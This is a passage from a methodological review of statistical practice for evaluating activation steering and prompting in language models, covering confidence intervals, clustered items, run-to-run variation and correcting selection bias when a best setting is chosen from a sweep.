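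Miller recommends the normal interval and sees no need for the bootstrap unless the sampling scheme or the metric is complicated. His argument assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for tests with thousands, so they disagree less than it seems. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the normal interval becomes safe, and argue that researchers should use a method that works at any size. This is hard to dispute for a single accuracy, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

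### Intervals for a difference

The best way to compare two methods on the same items is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired results, the only approach in their simulations that accounted for the pairing and still reached the intended coverage on small tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations with 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and samples from real benchmarks. Like them, he recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy and advises against the bootstrap, which never reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 items. But he found that an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian paired method and produced fewer false positives. He also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items.

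The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then applies the ordinary paired formula. Suppose A alone is right on 8 of 50 items and B alone on 2, a gap of 12 points. The ordinary paired interval runs from about 0 to 24 points, which is borderline significant. With the two added items, the counts become 9 and 3 out of 52, and the interval runs from −1.1 to 24.2 points. This interval includes 0, which agrees with an exact test: if A and B were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 8–2 would occur 11% of the time.

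*Don't Pass@k* suggests a stricter rule, which is to claim a difference between two methods only when their separate intervals do not overlap. For two methods near 70% on 50 items, the measured gap must then be about 25 points, twice what the paired comparison requires when the methods disagree on 20% of items. The rule produces few false claims but misses many real differences.

### Items, concepts, prompts and models

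All of these intervals treat the items as independent draws. Benchmark items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or 100 prompts about one concept, and a method that does well on one item in a group tends to do well on the others. The group then counts for less than its number of items suggests. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average score within each group before squaring them:

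clustered standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [Σ (item score − average score)]² )

If scores within a group are unrelated, their deviations mostly cancel and the formula gives a result close to the ordinary standard error. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as a single item. The same formula works for comparing two methods, with paired differences in place of scores.

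A steering method might be tested on 10 concepts with 100 items each and have accuracies of 95, 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 45 and 35%, which average 70%. The ordinary standard error for 1,000 items is 1.4 points, giving an interval from 67% to 73%. The clustered standard error starts by adding up the deviations from the 70% average within each concept. These sums are 100 × 0.25 = 25 for the best concept, 20 for the next, and so on down to −35. Their squares add up to 3,350, and dividing the square root, 57.9, by 1,000 gives 5.8 points, four times the ordinary value.

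With only ten groups, even this standard error is a little too small. The usual corrections multiply it by √(10/9) and replace 1.96 with 2.26, the value from Student's t distribution for ten observations. The interval then runs from 56% to 84%, about as wide as the one for 50 independent items.

That interval is for the average accuracy over all concepts of this kind. The accuracy on an eleventh concept is much less certain, because accuracies on the ten tested concepts have a standard deviation of 19 points. If accuracies across concepts follow a bell curve, a 95% range for the next concept runs from about 24% to the maximum of 100%. Testing another 1,000 items on the same ten concepts would hardly narrow this range.

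Survey statisticians have a shortcut for groups of equal size. If two items in the same group have a correlation ρ and each group has m items, grouping multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In the example, the design effect is about 18 even though the correlation is only 0.17, because each concept has so many items.

The effect of clustering varies a great deal across real benchmarks. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, ran a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school problems into templates and produces many variants of each. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates and checked how often the ordinary 95% interval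 contained the score on the full pool of problems.

| Templates | Problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so a reader could not detect the problem from it. Resampling whole templates helps, but 10 templates are too few to show how much templates differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage when the 40 tasks came from two repositories and 0% when they came from one, because every resample is then identical.

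Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, the typical estimate from 15 other questions was 0.74, so an interval for 10 templates should be 2.8 times wider. This correction restored coverage to at least 93%, but it worked less well when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Repositories differed from one another much less than templates did, with a correlation of about 0.04, so drawing 40 tasks from just two repositories raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

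The unit to count depends on the claim. To show that one honesty vector works on new honesty questions, a researcher needs many questions. Showing that the method works for new concepts requires many concepts, with the results for each reduced to one number before the interval is calculated. Similarly, claims about new prompt wordings or new models require many wordings or many models, and 1,000 items from one model in one prompt format provide little evidence for either. The study of 36 models by Da Silva and colleagues can support a general claim about models better than most studies can, although its models came from only 14 families.

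Repeated answers to one prompt should not be counted as separate prompts. Ong and colleagues generated 20 replies to each of 96 prompts at different steering strengths and reduced each set of 20 to a single slope, so their tests have 96 observations, not 1,920. The prompts cover six types of situation, with 16 prompts each, so the results are much weaker evidence about any other type.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when chatbots intervene to protect someone, ran each condition 30 times. Where a behaviour appeared in all 30 replies, its Wilson interval runs from 88.6% to 100%. But every reply was to the same scenario, so according to the paper, its intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios. Sharing prompts across trials can also make estimates much less precise. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated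 trials shared a prompt and a game, and resampling whole groups of trials made the intervals for individual models typically 4.1 times wider than the Wilson intervals.

### Errors that an interval leaves out

A confidence interval for the winner of a sweep is centred too high if it is calculated from the same data used to pick the winner. In the earlier example of 32 tied settings, each scored on its own 50 items, the winner's 95% Wilson interval contains the true accuracy of 50% in only about 35% of repetitions. A larger test hardly helps when settings are tied, because the selection bias and the interval's width shrink at the same rate. Even with unlimited items, the interval would contain the true accuracy in only 44% of repetitions.

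Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, trained a model to write C++ and tested it on 26 tasks. Their best version solved an average of 11.75 tasks at the first attempt, with a bootstrap interval from 8 to 15.5. That average comes from a "selected best-four cohort" of evaluation runs, and six of the 26 tasks were also in the training data. Mishra and colleagues disclose both facts and note that the interval does not correct for the selection. The interval is already wide, but it describes only the variation among tasks. Given the selection and the overlap with the training data, the true score is probably lower than 11.75.

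Intervals computed from a judge model's scores don't account for the judge's bias. Arawjo simulated biased judges scoring equally good methods, and ordinary tests on those scores found far too many significant differences. For ratings on a 1 to 5 scale, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge's agreement with human raters was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, a level researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small systematic bias looks significant when the judge has little random error. Arawjo recommends having people also rate a random subset of at least 15 items, then using the differences between their ratings and the judge's to correct both the estimate and its interval.

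## How much does a result change when the experiment is repeated?

The intervals in the previous section estimate how far a score would move if the researcher drew new test items and kept everything else the same. Another group repeating a steering experiment would usually change other things too. For example, they might fit the vector on different examples, reword the prompt or use another grader. Some of these changes move the score much more than others.

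### What a repetition can change

| What changes | Steering | In-context methods |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting examples or demonstrations | Changes the vector | Changes the prompt |
| Order of the examples | No effect on a difference of means, but can change a vector made from demonstrations | Changes the prompt |
| Training seed | Matters only for methods that train the vector step by step | Matters only if a trained component picks the demonstrations |
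| Sampled output | Matters when the model writes text at a temperature above zero | Same |
| Prompt template | Can change both the vector and the test | Changes the test |
| Grader | Matters when a person or model rates free text | Same |
| Numerical precision | Can tip near-ties | Same |

A single run uses one setting for each experimental choice, such as the steering vector or prompt template. Changing one of these can shift the results on many items together, and the run's standard error doesn't include that variation.

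### Refitting on other examples

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 ways of making a model express a concept, including prompting and fine-tuning. To measure how much each method depends on the examples it learns from, they fitted it five times per concept, each time on a different subset of 24 of the 144 labelled rows. They kept the training seed, the steering strength and the 20 test prompts the same.

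GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The score of a reply is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the ratings is zero. The gain is the average score with the method minus the average score without it. For each concept, Yang and colleagues took the standard deviation of the five gains, then averaged these standard deviations over 50 concepts. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B-it, a small open model from 2024.

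| Method | How it works | Average gain | Spread over subsets | Spread / gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | A prompt that another model writes for each concept | 0.785 | 0 | 0% |
| A-PSR | Trained vectors at all layers, with a strength that varies by token | 0.628 | 0.119 | 19% |
| LoReFT | A trained edit to a few dimensions of the activation | 0.534 | 0.124 | 23% |
| LoRA | A small trained addition to the weights | 0.392 | 0.100 | 25% |
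| SFT (20 concepts only) | Ordinary fine-tuning of the weights | 0.375 | 0.161 | 43% |
| HyperSteer | A network that turns a description into a vector | 0.251 | 0.092 | 37% |
| RePS | A vector trained on preferences between replies | 0.202 | 0.080 | 40% |
| S-PSR | A-PSR at a single layer | 0.128 | 0.080 | 63% |
| ReFT-r1 | A single trained direction | 0.103 | 0.063 | 61% |
| DiffMean | The difference of means | 0.027 | 0.039 | 147% |
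| Random control | DiffMean with shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.034 | n/a |

For the best steering method, the gain on a typical concept varied by about a fifth of its size between subsets. For DiffMean, the spread was larger than the gain, so a researcher with only one subset of 24 rows could easily find that steering helped when another subset would show the opposite.

Prompting doesn't use the labelled rows, which are what the test varied, so the zero for Prompt Steering is not evidence of stability. The model sampled its replies at a temperature of 1, so a spread of exactly zero means that the prompted replies were the same in all five runs, probably because Yang and colleagues fixed the sampling seed or reused the replies.

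For the other methods, even a slightly different vector leads to different sampled replies, so the spread mixes the effect of the examples with sampling noise. The noise could be a large part of the spread. If resampling typically changes the score of a reply by 0.5, the average of 20 replies has a standard deviation of 0.5/√20 = 0.11, almost as large as the whole spread for A-PSR. Sampling new replies several times with the same vector would show how much of the spread is noise.

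If the deviations are independent across concepts, average performance is more reliable than the table suggests. A-PSR's average over 50 concepts would have a spread of about 0.12/√50 = 0.017, and its lead of 0.09 over LoReFT would probably hold with new subsets. But when steering towards one concept with one subset, LoReFT would beat A-PSR about three times in ten, if the concept has average gains and the two methods vary independently.

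Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength once, from a run on all 144 rows. Repeating the full experiment would mean choosing it again for each subset, which could change both the gains and their spread. More examples should also make the results steadier, although methods differ in how many they need. On the larger Gemma-2-9B-it, HyperSteer and DiffMean kept a relatively large share of their full-data gain with only a few examples, while A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more.

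### How many pairs does a stable vector need?

Researchers can also compare the steering vectors directly, without generating any text. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) did this for contrastive activation addition on 36 datasets about assistant behaviour, using layer 13 of the chat version of Llama 2 7B. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 of each size, and measured the cosine similarity between each subset's vector and the reference. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

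Most datasets passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets and used 250 in his other experiments.

These similarities are somewhat too high as a guide to what a repetition with new data would give, because Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A simple model can estimate the difference. Suppose that the activation difference of each pair is a shared vector s plus an error, and that the errors of different pairs point in unrelated directions, as random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always do. Let r be the average squared length of an error divided by the squared length of s. Averaging n pairs divides the squared error by n, so

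similarity to the true direction = 1 / √(1 + r/n)

similarity between vectors from two separate sets of n pairs = 1 / (1 + r/n)

similarity to a 500-pair vector that includes the same n pairs = √((1 + r/500) / (1 + r/n))

For a dataset that reaches exactly 0.95 with 150 pairs in Braun's test, the last formula gives r ≈ 24. The other values follow from this value of r.

| Pairs | Similarity to the 500-pair reference | Similarity to the true direction | Similarity between two separate fits |
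|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 250 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Two groups that each collected 150 fresh pairs for such a dataset would therefore get vectors with a similarity of about 0.86, not 0.95. With 15 pairs each, the similarity would be low. Braun and colleagues report the same pattern. Vectors for a single prompt type varied so much with 5 to 30 examples that the variation hid the differences between prompt types, but their similarity exceeded 0.99 with 200 to 500 examples. This is higher than the table's figure because r is smaller for many datasets, and possibly also because large random draws from the same dataset overlap.

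Under this model, a dataset needs far fewer pairs when each pair's difference is more similar to the shared vector. That similarity is 1/√(1+r), or about 0.2 when r is 24, in which case it takes about 225 pairs to reach a similarity of 0.95 to the true direction. If the similarity for a single pair is 0.5, r is 3 and 28 pairs are enough. Braun found this relationship in the data. Vectors converged faster on datasets where steering worked well, which were also the datasets whose individual differences agreed more in direction.

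A steering vector's direction can change a lot without a similarly large change in behaviour. Braun and colleagues fitted vectors on the same examples with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five demonstrations or the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had pairwise similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but all seven types had a positive average effect and none was clearly better than the others. Testing whether a result is stable therefore requires repeating the scoring too, because comparing vectors alone can make the result look less stable than it is.

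### Prompt order, format and wording

The best-known findings on prompts come from models that are now old. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) showed that reordering the same demonstrations could move a model from near the best published accuracy to near random guessing. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the prompt's formatting could change Llama 2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. That was the largest gap in a big search, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

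Wording still matters in newer models, though the clearest evidence involves smaller changes. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewriting an already good instruction raised Qwen3.5-4B's held-out accuracy on TREC by 4.3 points, which is as large as many published differences between methods.

An average can also hide the effect of wording. Yang and colleagues tested both a fixed instruction to include the concept and prompts that a model had written for each concept. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the gain was 0.60 with the fixed instruction and 0.84 with the written prompts. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the gains were nearly equal, at 0.98 and 1.03. But the fixed instruction raised concept expression by 1.45 and lowered relevance by 0.51, while the written prompts raised expression by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

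Steering results also depend on the test prompt, as Todd and colleagues found with other templates. Yang and colleagues changed the prompts more, translating them from English into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish while keeping each method's strength fixed. The table shows the average gain in the four languages as a share of the English gain.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B-it | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
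| Prompt Steering | 100% | 95% |
| A-PSR | 92% | 96% |
| HyperSteer | 57% | 76% |
| DiffMean | 46% | 88% |
| FLAS (a trained network that moves activations in several steps) | 43% | 70% |

DiffMean's loss on the smaller model came from larger penalties for fluency, which rose from 0.26 to 0.58, and relevance, which rose from 0.27 to 0.61. Its effect on the concept was 0.31 in both English and the other languages, so scoring only the concept would have made the method appear to transfer perfectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the strength on the English prompts may also have raised the English gains slightly, which would make the shares a little too low.

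### Graders and rounding errors

Changing the grader can change a result even if every reply stays the same. In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) built a steering vector from selected clusters of activations instead of the mean of all activations. They then gave 104 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and scored the replies in three ways. The table shows how many replies each grader counted as a failure to refuse safely.

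| Grader | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 53 | 72 |
| HarmBench classifier | 1 | 3 |
| Search for standard refusal phrases | 3 | 4 |

Steering raised the failure rate by 18 points according to the first grader, but changed only one or two replies according to the other two. Without steering, 101 of the 104 replies contained a standard refusal phrase, so Llama Guard probably flagged many refusals as unsafe. Repeating the experiment with Llama Guard alone, however many times, would not have revealed this. Guérand and Nguyen themselves warn that such scores can change with the judge's prompt or software, even when the replies stay the same.

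Rounding errors have a much smaller effect. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, chose which layers to steer for each input. To set an upper limit on what this choice can achieve, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers out of 32 on each input and kept the set that most raised the probability of the correct answer. When they repeated this search under controlled conditions, the chosen set changed for 3.0% of the inputs that steering had room to improve.

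Nelwan and Wicaksono computed in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. A graphics processor can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding enough to swap two nearly tied sets of layers. Because the sets were nearly tied, the swaps did not affect the average improvement. Nelwan and Wicaksono advise anyone reproducing the work to compare the improvement rather than the exact layers.

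The 3.0% is a lower limit on how often the picks would change in a real repetition. Nelwan and Wicaksono used one prompt template per model and trained each layer predictor once, and they note that they did not measure sensitivity to the template or the training seed.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Some variation in steering results is between inputs rather than between repeated runs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for several datasets steering moved nearly half the inputs away from the intended behaviour. Braun and colleagues later found that this happened to about a third of inputs on average. Both studies measured the model's logits, which involve no sampling, so rerunning the test with the same vector would move the same inputs the same way.

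To see how an average can hide these inputs, suppose that the effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

share of inputs that move the wrong way = Φ(−μ/σ)

A share of one third means that μ is only 0.43σ. With 500 test inputs, the standard error of the mean is σ/√500, or 0.045σ, so the mean is more than nine standard errors above zero. A paper that reports only the mean and its interval would present this as a clear success, which is correct for the average. A share near one half means that the vector has almost no average effect on that dataset, not that steering reverses the behaviour.

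Braun's thesis links the share to how well the training differences agree. Across the 36 datasets, a higher average similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector went with larger effects and fewer inputs moving the wrong way. If the differences point in many directions, their mean is a poor approximation to most of them. A second measure predicted the same outcomes. Braun projected the activations for matching and opposite answers onto the steering vector and calculated

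d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

A large d′ means the two groups hardly overlap along the vector. Both measures use only the fitting data, so a researcher can calculate them before running any tests. They predict which datasets steering will work badly on, but not which inputs within a dataset it will move in the wrong direction. Braun tested them on only one model.

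Papers should therefore report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way beside the mean, along with the spread of the effects, for example the 10th and 90th percentiles. When each answer is either right or wrong, they should report how many answers changed in each direction. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted these changes over 2,400 test cases. Steering at a fixed set of the five layers that worked best on average corrected 228 wrong answers and made 249 right ones wrong. Accuracy fell by only 21 answers, or 0.9 points, although steering changed whether the answer was correct in a fifth of all cases.

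Splitting the results by correct answer can explain such a pattern. On Llama 3 8B, steering at the fixed layers lowered scores on questions whose correct answer was "no" but raised them by roughly 10 to 19 points where it was "yes". The vectors seem to have partly encoded the word "yes" as well as the behaviour.

### How many runs are enough?

For R independent runs with average score x̄ and standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the long-run average is

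x̄ ± t × s/√R

The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger than 1.96 because a standard deviation from a few runs is uncertain. With five runs, t is 2.78. Using 1.96 instead would give an interval that contains the true average only 88% of the time.

Guérand and Nguyen ran their chosen setting with five random seeds and measured how much better their vector separated harmful from harmless prompts than a difference of means did. The five gains were 0.0082, 0.0077, 0.0075, 0.0127 and 0.0100. Their average is 0.0092 and their standard deviation is 0.0022, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.0092 ± 2.78 × 0.0022/√5, or about 0.0065 to 0.0119. The gain is consistent across seeds but tiny, since the difference of means already scored about 1.97 at a neighbouring layer of the same model.

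The next table gives the half-width of the interval as a multiple of the standard deviation between runs. The last column, t × √(1 + 1/R), is for a reader who plans to fit one vector and wants to predict the result of that single further run.

| Runs | t | Half-width for the average | Half-width for one further run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
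| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval for the average, so five is a reasonable minimum. Two runs can reveal a large problem but are too few to give a useful interval. The last column hardly improves after ten runs because more runs make the average more precise but don't make individual runs more alike.

Comparing two methods takes more runs when the gap between them is small. For 80% power, each method needs about 6 runs if the gap is twice the standard deviation between runs, 17 if it equals the standard deviation, and 64 if it is half the standard deviation. Using the same subsets and seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed, just as testing on the same items does.

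More runs help little once the test items are the main source of uncertainty. If the standard deviation across runs is 3 points and the choice of items contributes a standard error of 2 points, the combined standard error with R runs is √(3²/R + 2²). That is 3.6 points with one run, 2.4 with five and 2.1 with twenty. After five runs, adding test items would reduce the error more than adding seeds.

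As with test items, what to vary depends on the claim. Five runs with different seeds but the same fitting examples support a claim about those examples only. If each run uses new examples, a new seed and a new template, the standard deviation reflects the combined effect of all three. Changing one at a time shows which of them causes the variation.

### Rerunning only the winner

Researchers often sweep over many settings, pick the best one and then rerun it with new seeds to show that its score was not luck. On the same test items, this checks only part of the luck. The winner's score is

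measured score = true score + item luck + run noise

Item luck is the part of a setting's score that depends on which questions are in the test, so it stays the same in every rerun on those questions. Run noise changes with each run. Choosing the highest-scoring setting in a sweep favours settings whose scores were raised by both, and rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes only the bias from run noise.

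Suppose 32 settings are equally good, and their scores have independent item luck with a standard deviation of 5 points and run noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The combined standard deviation is √(5² + 3²) = 5.83 points, so by the selection bias formula the winner's first score is about 2.07 × 5.83 = 12.1 points too high. Run noise accounts for 9/34 of the variance, or 3.2 of those points, so the average of many reruns would still be about 8.9 points too high. Five reruns would typically give an interval of ±3.7 points around that inflated average, which is too narrow to include the true score. Guérand and Nguyen's interval has this limitation because they searched for the setting with the largest gain on held-out activations and then reran it on the same data split. Measuring how much of a winning score is item luck requires items that were not used in the sweep.

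## How can a setting be chosen without inflating the reported result?

The simplest way to keep some items out of the sweep is to divide the labelled items at random into a selection set and a test set before it starts. The researcher runs every setting on the selection set, picks the one with the highest score, and runs it once on the test set. Luck on the selection items influences the choice but doesn't carry over to the test items, so the test score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen setting's performance.

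A separate test set prevents inflated results only if no choices depend on its scores. If a researcher sees a disappointing test score, adds more steering strengths to the sweep and tests again, the test set has become a second selection set. The same happens if the researcher chooses the prompt template, the grader or the rule for discarding incoherent replies after seeing test scores.

### One split of 150 items

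Suppose a researcher has 150 labelled items and 32 settings with accuracies near 70%. The settings' true scores have a spread of 3 points, and their errors correlate at 0.8. The earlier formulas for real gain and selection bias give these values, in percentage points.

| Items for choosing | Items for scoring | Real gain over the average setting | Selection bias in the score | Half-width of the 95% interval |
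|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | The same 150 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.1 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 75 | 75 | 4.9 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 4.5 | 0 | 9.0 |

A perfect choice would gain 6.2 points. Choosing on 50 items and scoring on the other 100 removes the 1.7 points of bias, but the interval is wider and the chosen setting is on average 0.9 points worse than one chosen on all 150. Choosing again on all 150 items after recording the test score recovers the 0.9 points, though the recorded score then tends to be slightly too low for the final setting.

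In a single experiment, the score without a split can be closer to the truth. Its typical error (the root mean square, which combines bias and noise) is 4.0 points here, compared with 4.6 for the 50/100 split. But averaging over many behaviours reduces noise but not selection bias. For an average over ten behaviours with 150 items each, the typical error is 2.0 points without the split and 1.4 with it.

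*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares different sources for the activations that make up a steering vector. For each of five random splits, the study chose the source layer, the steered layer and the strength using only validation questions, then scored the result on separate test questions. Vectors from the last prompt token beat vectors averaged over the answer by 19.8 points of steering success on a Llama model (uncertainty interval 14.7 to 24.9) and by 28.7 on a Qwen model (21.9 to 35.4). These intervals also cover the variation between splits, which a single split cannot measure.

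### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation lets every item serve as a test item without ever scoring a setting on items that helped to choose it. With 150 items, the steps are:

1. Divide the items at random into five outer folds of 30.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 120 items into five inner folds of 24.
3. Fit each setting on four inner folds, score it on the fifth, rotate until every inner fold has been the fifth, and average. Pick the setting with the highest average.
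4. Refit that setting on all 120 items and score it on the 30 set aside.
5. Do the same for the other four outer folds, and average the five outer scores.

The five rounds may pick different settings, so their average score estimates how well the whole procedure, including the sweep and the choice of setting, works with 120 labelled items. A paper should not present this average as the score of one layer at one strength.

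A method needs the inner folds only when it fits something to the labelled items. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, a fixed prompt and a frozen model normally give the same output for an item whichever fold it is in. The same is true of a steering vector fitted on separate data. In both cases, the researcher can skip the inner folds and choose the setting by its average score on the 120 items.

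This version needs almost no extra computing. The researcher runs each setting once on every item, stores the scores, and then averages them in different groups. For 110 settings, that takes 16,500 runs. If the vector comes from the labelled items, every inner fold needs a new vector, and the sweep takes about 66,000 runs.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the full procedure on a much larger scale. They predicted 484 facts about 15-year-olds and their families from survey answers collected up to age 9. For each outcome, they trained up to 15,160 models, using five inner folds to choose a model and five outer folds to score the chosen model. A full run took 959 hours of computing.

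Nested cross-validation corrects only for choices made inside the loop. Cantrell and colleagues had also refined their data cleaning and their ranges of model settings outside the loop by looking at results. They therefore excluded half of the 4,242 families from all this work and plan to run the finished procedure on them once.

### When choosing does more harm than good

A test that doesn't inflate the result can also show that a search was not worth doing. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained image classifiers 450 times, 50 for each of nine combinations of model and dataset. The aim was to use training logs to narrow the confidence intervals for comparisons between models. If runs with a low validation loss early in training tend to finish with high accuracy, the early loss predicts part of the final accuracy, and subtracting that part reduces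 the variation between runs.

The logs contained 672 to 1,719 statistics for each combination. Huang sorted them into five families and searched each family for the best statistic, making 45 searches in total. When he used all 50 runs to pick the statistic, the adjustment appeared to reduce the variation in 44 of the 45. But it increased the variation in 39 of them when he picked the statistic using about 40 runs and tested it on the rest.

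The harm came from picking a statistic from so many candidates with so few runs, not from the nested check. This selection added more noise than it removed, and the first method hid that. With 40 runs, the best of 100 unrelated statistics typically has a correlation of about 0.4 with final accuracy by chance. The strongest real correlations that Huang reports for early statistics are about 0.5, so a search can easily miss them.

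A statistic fixed in advance did better than one found by searching the logs. Huang used the validation loss a third of the way through training, which reduced the variation in five of the nine combinations and never increased it by more than 6%. Searching all the logs for the best statistic increased the variation in six of the nine, by up to 41%. With 50 runs per model, the fixed adjustment narrowed eight of nine intervals for differences between models by 2% to 9%, but with 10 runs it widened all nine, because the size of even a single adjustment has to be estimated from the data. The models were image classifiers, and the searches were for statistics rather than steering settings, but the same difficulty arises in a sweep over many nearly tied settings with a few dozen items.

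### Correcting the winning score

A researcher who cannot spare any items can choose on all of them and then subtract an estimate of the selection bias. The bootstrap, used above for intervals, also provides one. The researcher resamples the items many times, keeping all the settings' scores on an item together, and finds the winner in each resample. Then

estimated bias = average of [winner's score in the resample − the same setting's score on the original items]

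The standard bootstrap corrects too little when settings are tied, because it treats chance differences in the original scores as real. Suppose each setting's original score has an error e, and resampling adds a second error e* of the same typical size. The setting that wins the resample has the largest e + e*, which averages m_k × √2 standard errors. On average, half of this comes from e*, and only e* is included in the bias estimate. The estimated bias is therefore m_k/√2 standard errors, while the true bias is m_k standard errors. With normally distributed noise, the correction removes 71% of the bias, however many tied settings there are.

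The m-out-of-n bootstrap uses resamples smaller than the data, which makes the second error larger and the correction stronger. If the resample is 1/c the size of the data, the correction for tied settings is c/√(1+c) times the true bias. The correction is 15% too large when the resample is half the size of the data, and three times the true bias when it is a tenth of the size.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared such corrections in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 observations. One bootstrap, which drew only 7 observations per resample when there were 100, pushed estimates well below the true value when the options were tied or nearly tied. Sample splitting left almost no bias, but it left fewer observations for choosing and for scoring. Cross-fitting, which chooses on one half and scores on the other, then swaps the halves and averages, also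 left almost no bias.

When one option was clearly better, the uncorrected maximum was the most accurate estimate. Berman and colleagues recommend it once the two options differ by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 2 to 4 standard errors at their sample sizes. At that point little bias remains, and the corrections mainly add noise. No method was best in every case, and a researcher does not know in advance whether the settings are nearly tied.

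*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests corrections on language model leaderboards. Without a correction, the top model's score was about 1.4 points too high. The standard bootstrap removed 0.95 points, or two thirds of the bias, close to the 71% expected for ties. An m-out-of-n bootstrap removed 1.20 points. Sample splitting left a bias of 0.06 points, but its typical error was 1.64 points, compared with 1.55 for the m-out-of-n bootstrap and 1.62 for the standard one. These differences in error would be hard to notice in a single result, so correcting at all matters more than which of these methods is used.

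Shrinkage, another correction, pulls the winning setting's score towards the average of all settings, in proportion to how much of the spread between settings looks like noise. On the leaderboards, its typical error was 1.75 points, the largest of the four corrections. It also suits many layer sweeps poorly, because when only a few layers work, the average consists mostly of layers that do nothing, and shrinkage can pull a good layer's score down too far.

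Selective inference produces an interval that accounts for having chosen the setting with the highest score. Because that score must be higher than the runner-up's, its possible values follow a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The interval contains the true values for which the observed score would not be unusual under this cut-off curve. If the runner-up is very close, the interval can become infinitely long. Berman and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid version that limits the length, and they recommend it for some purposes when the gap between options is moderate. But with small samples of right-or-wrong outcomes, the hybrid intervals contained the true value too rarely.

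All these corrections need the scores of every setting the researcher tried. If a paper leaves out two prompt formats that did badly in an early trial, the bootstrap cannot correct for them. Evaluating the chosen setting on a test set that played no part in the choice removes the bias from those attempts too, even if nobody recorded them.

### Leaving out the sweep

If the researcher fixes a setting before anyone sees a score, the reported result has no selection bias, and all the labelled items can be used for testing. But a default setting may work poorly. In Da Silva and colleagues' study of 36 models, function vectors worked much less often at default settings than after a full search.

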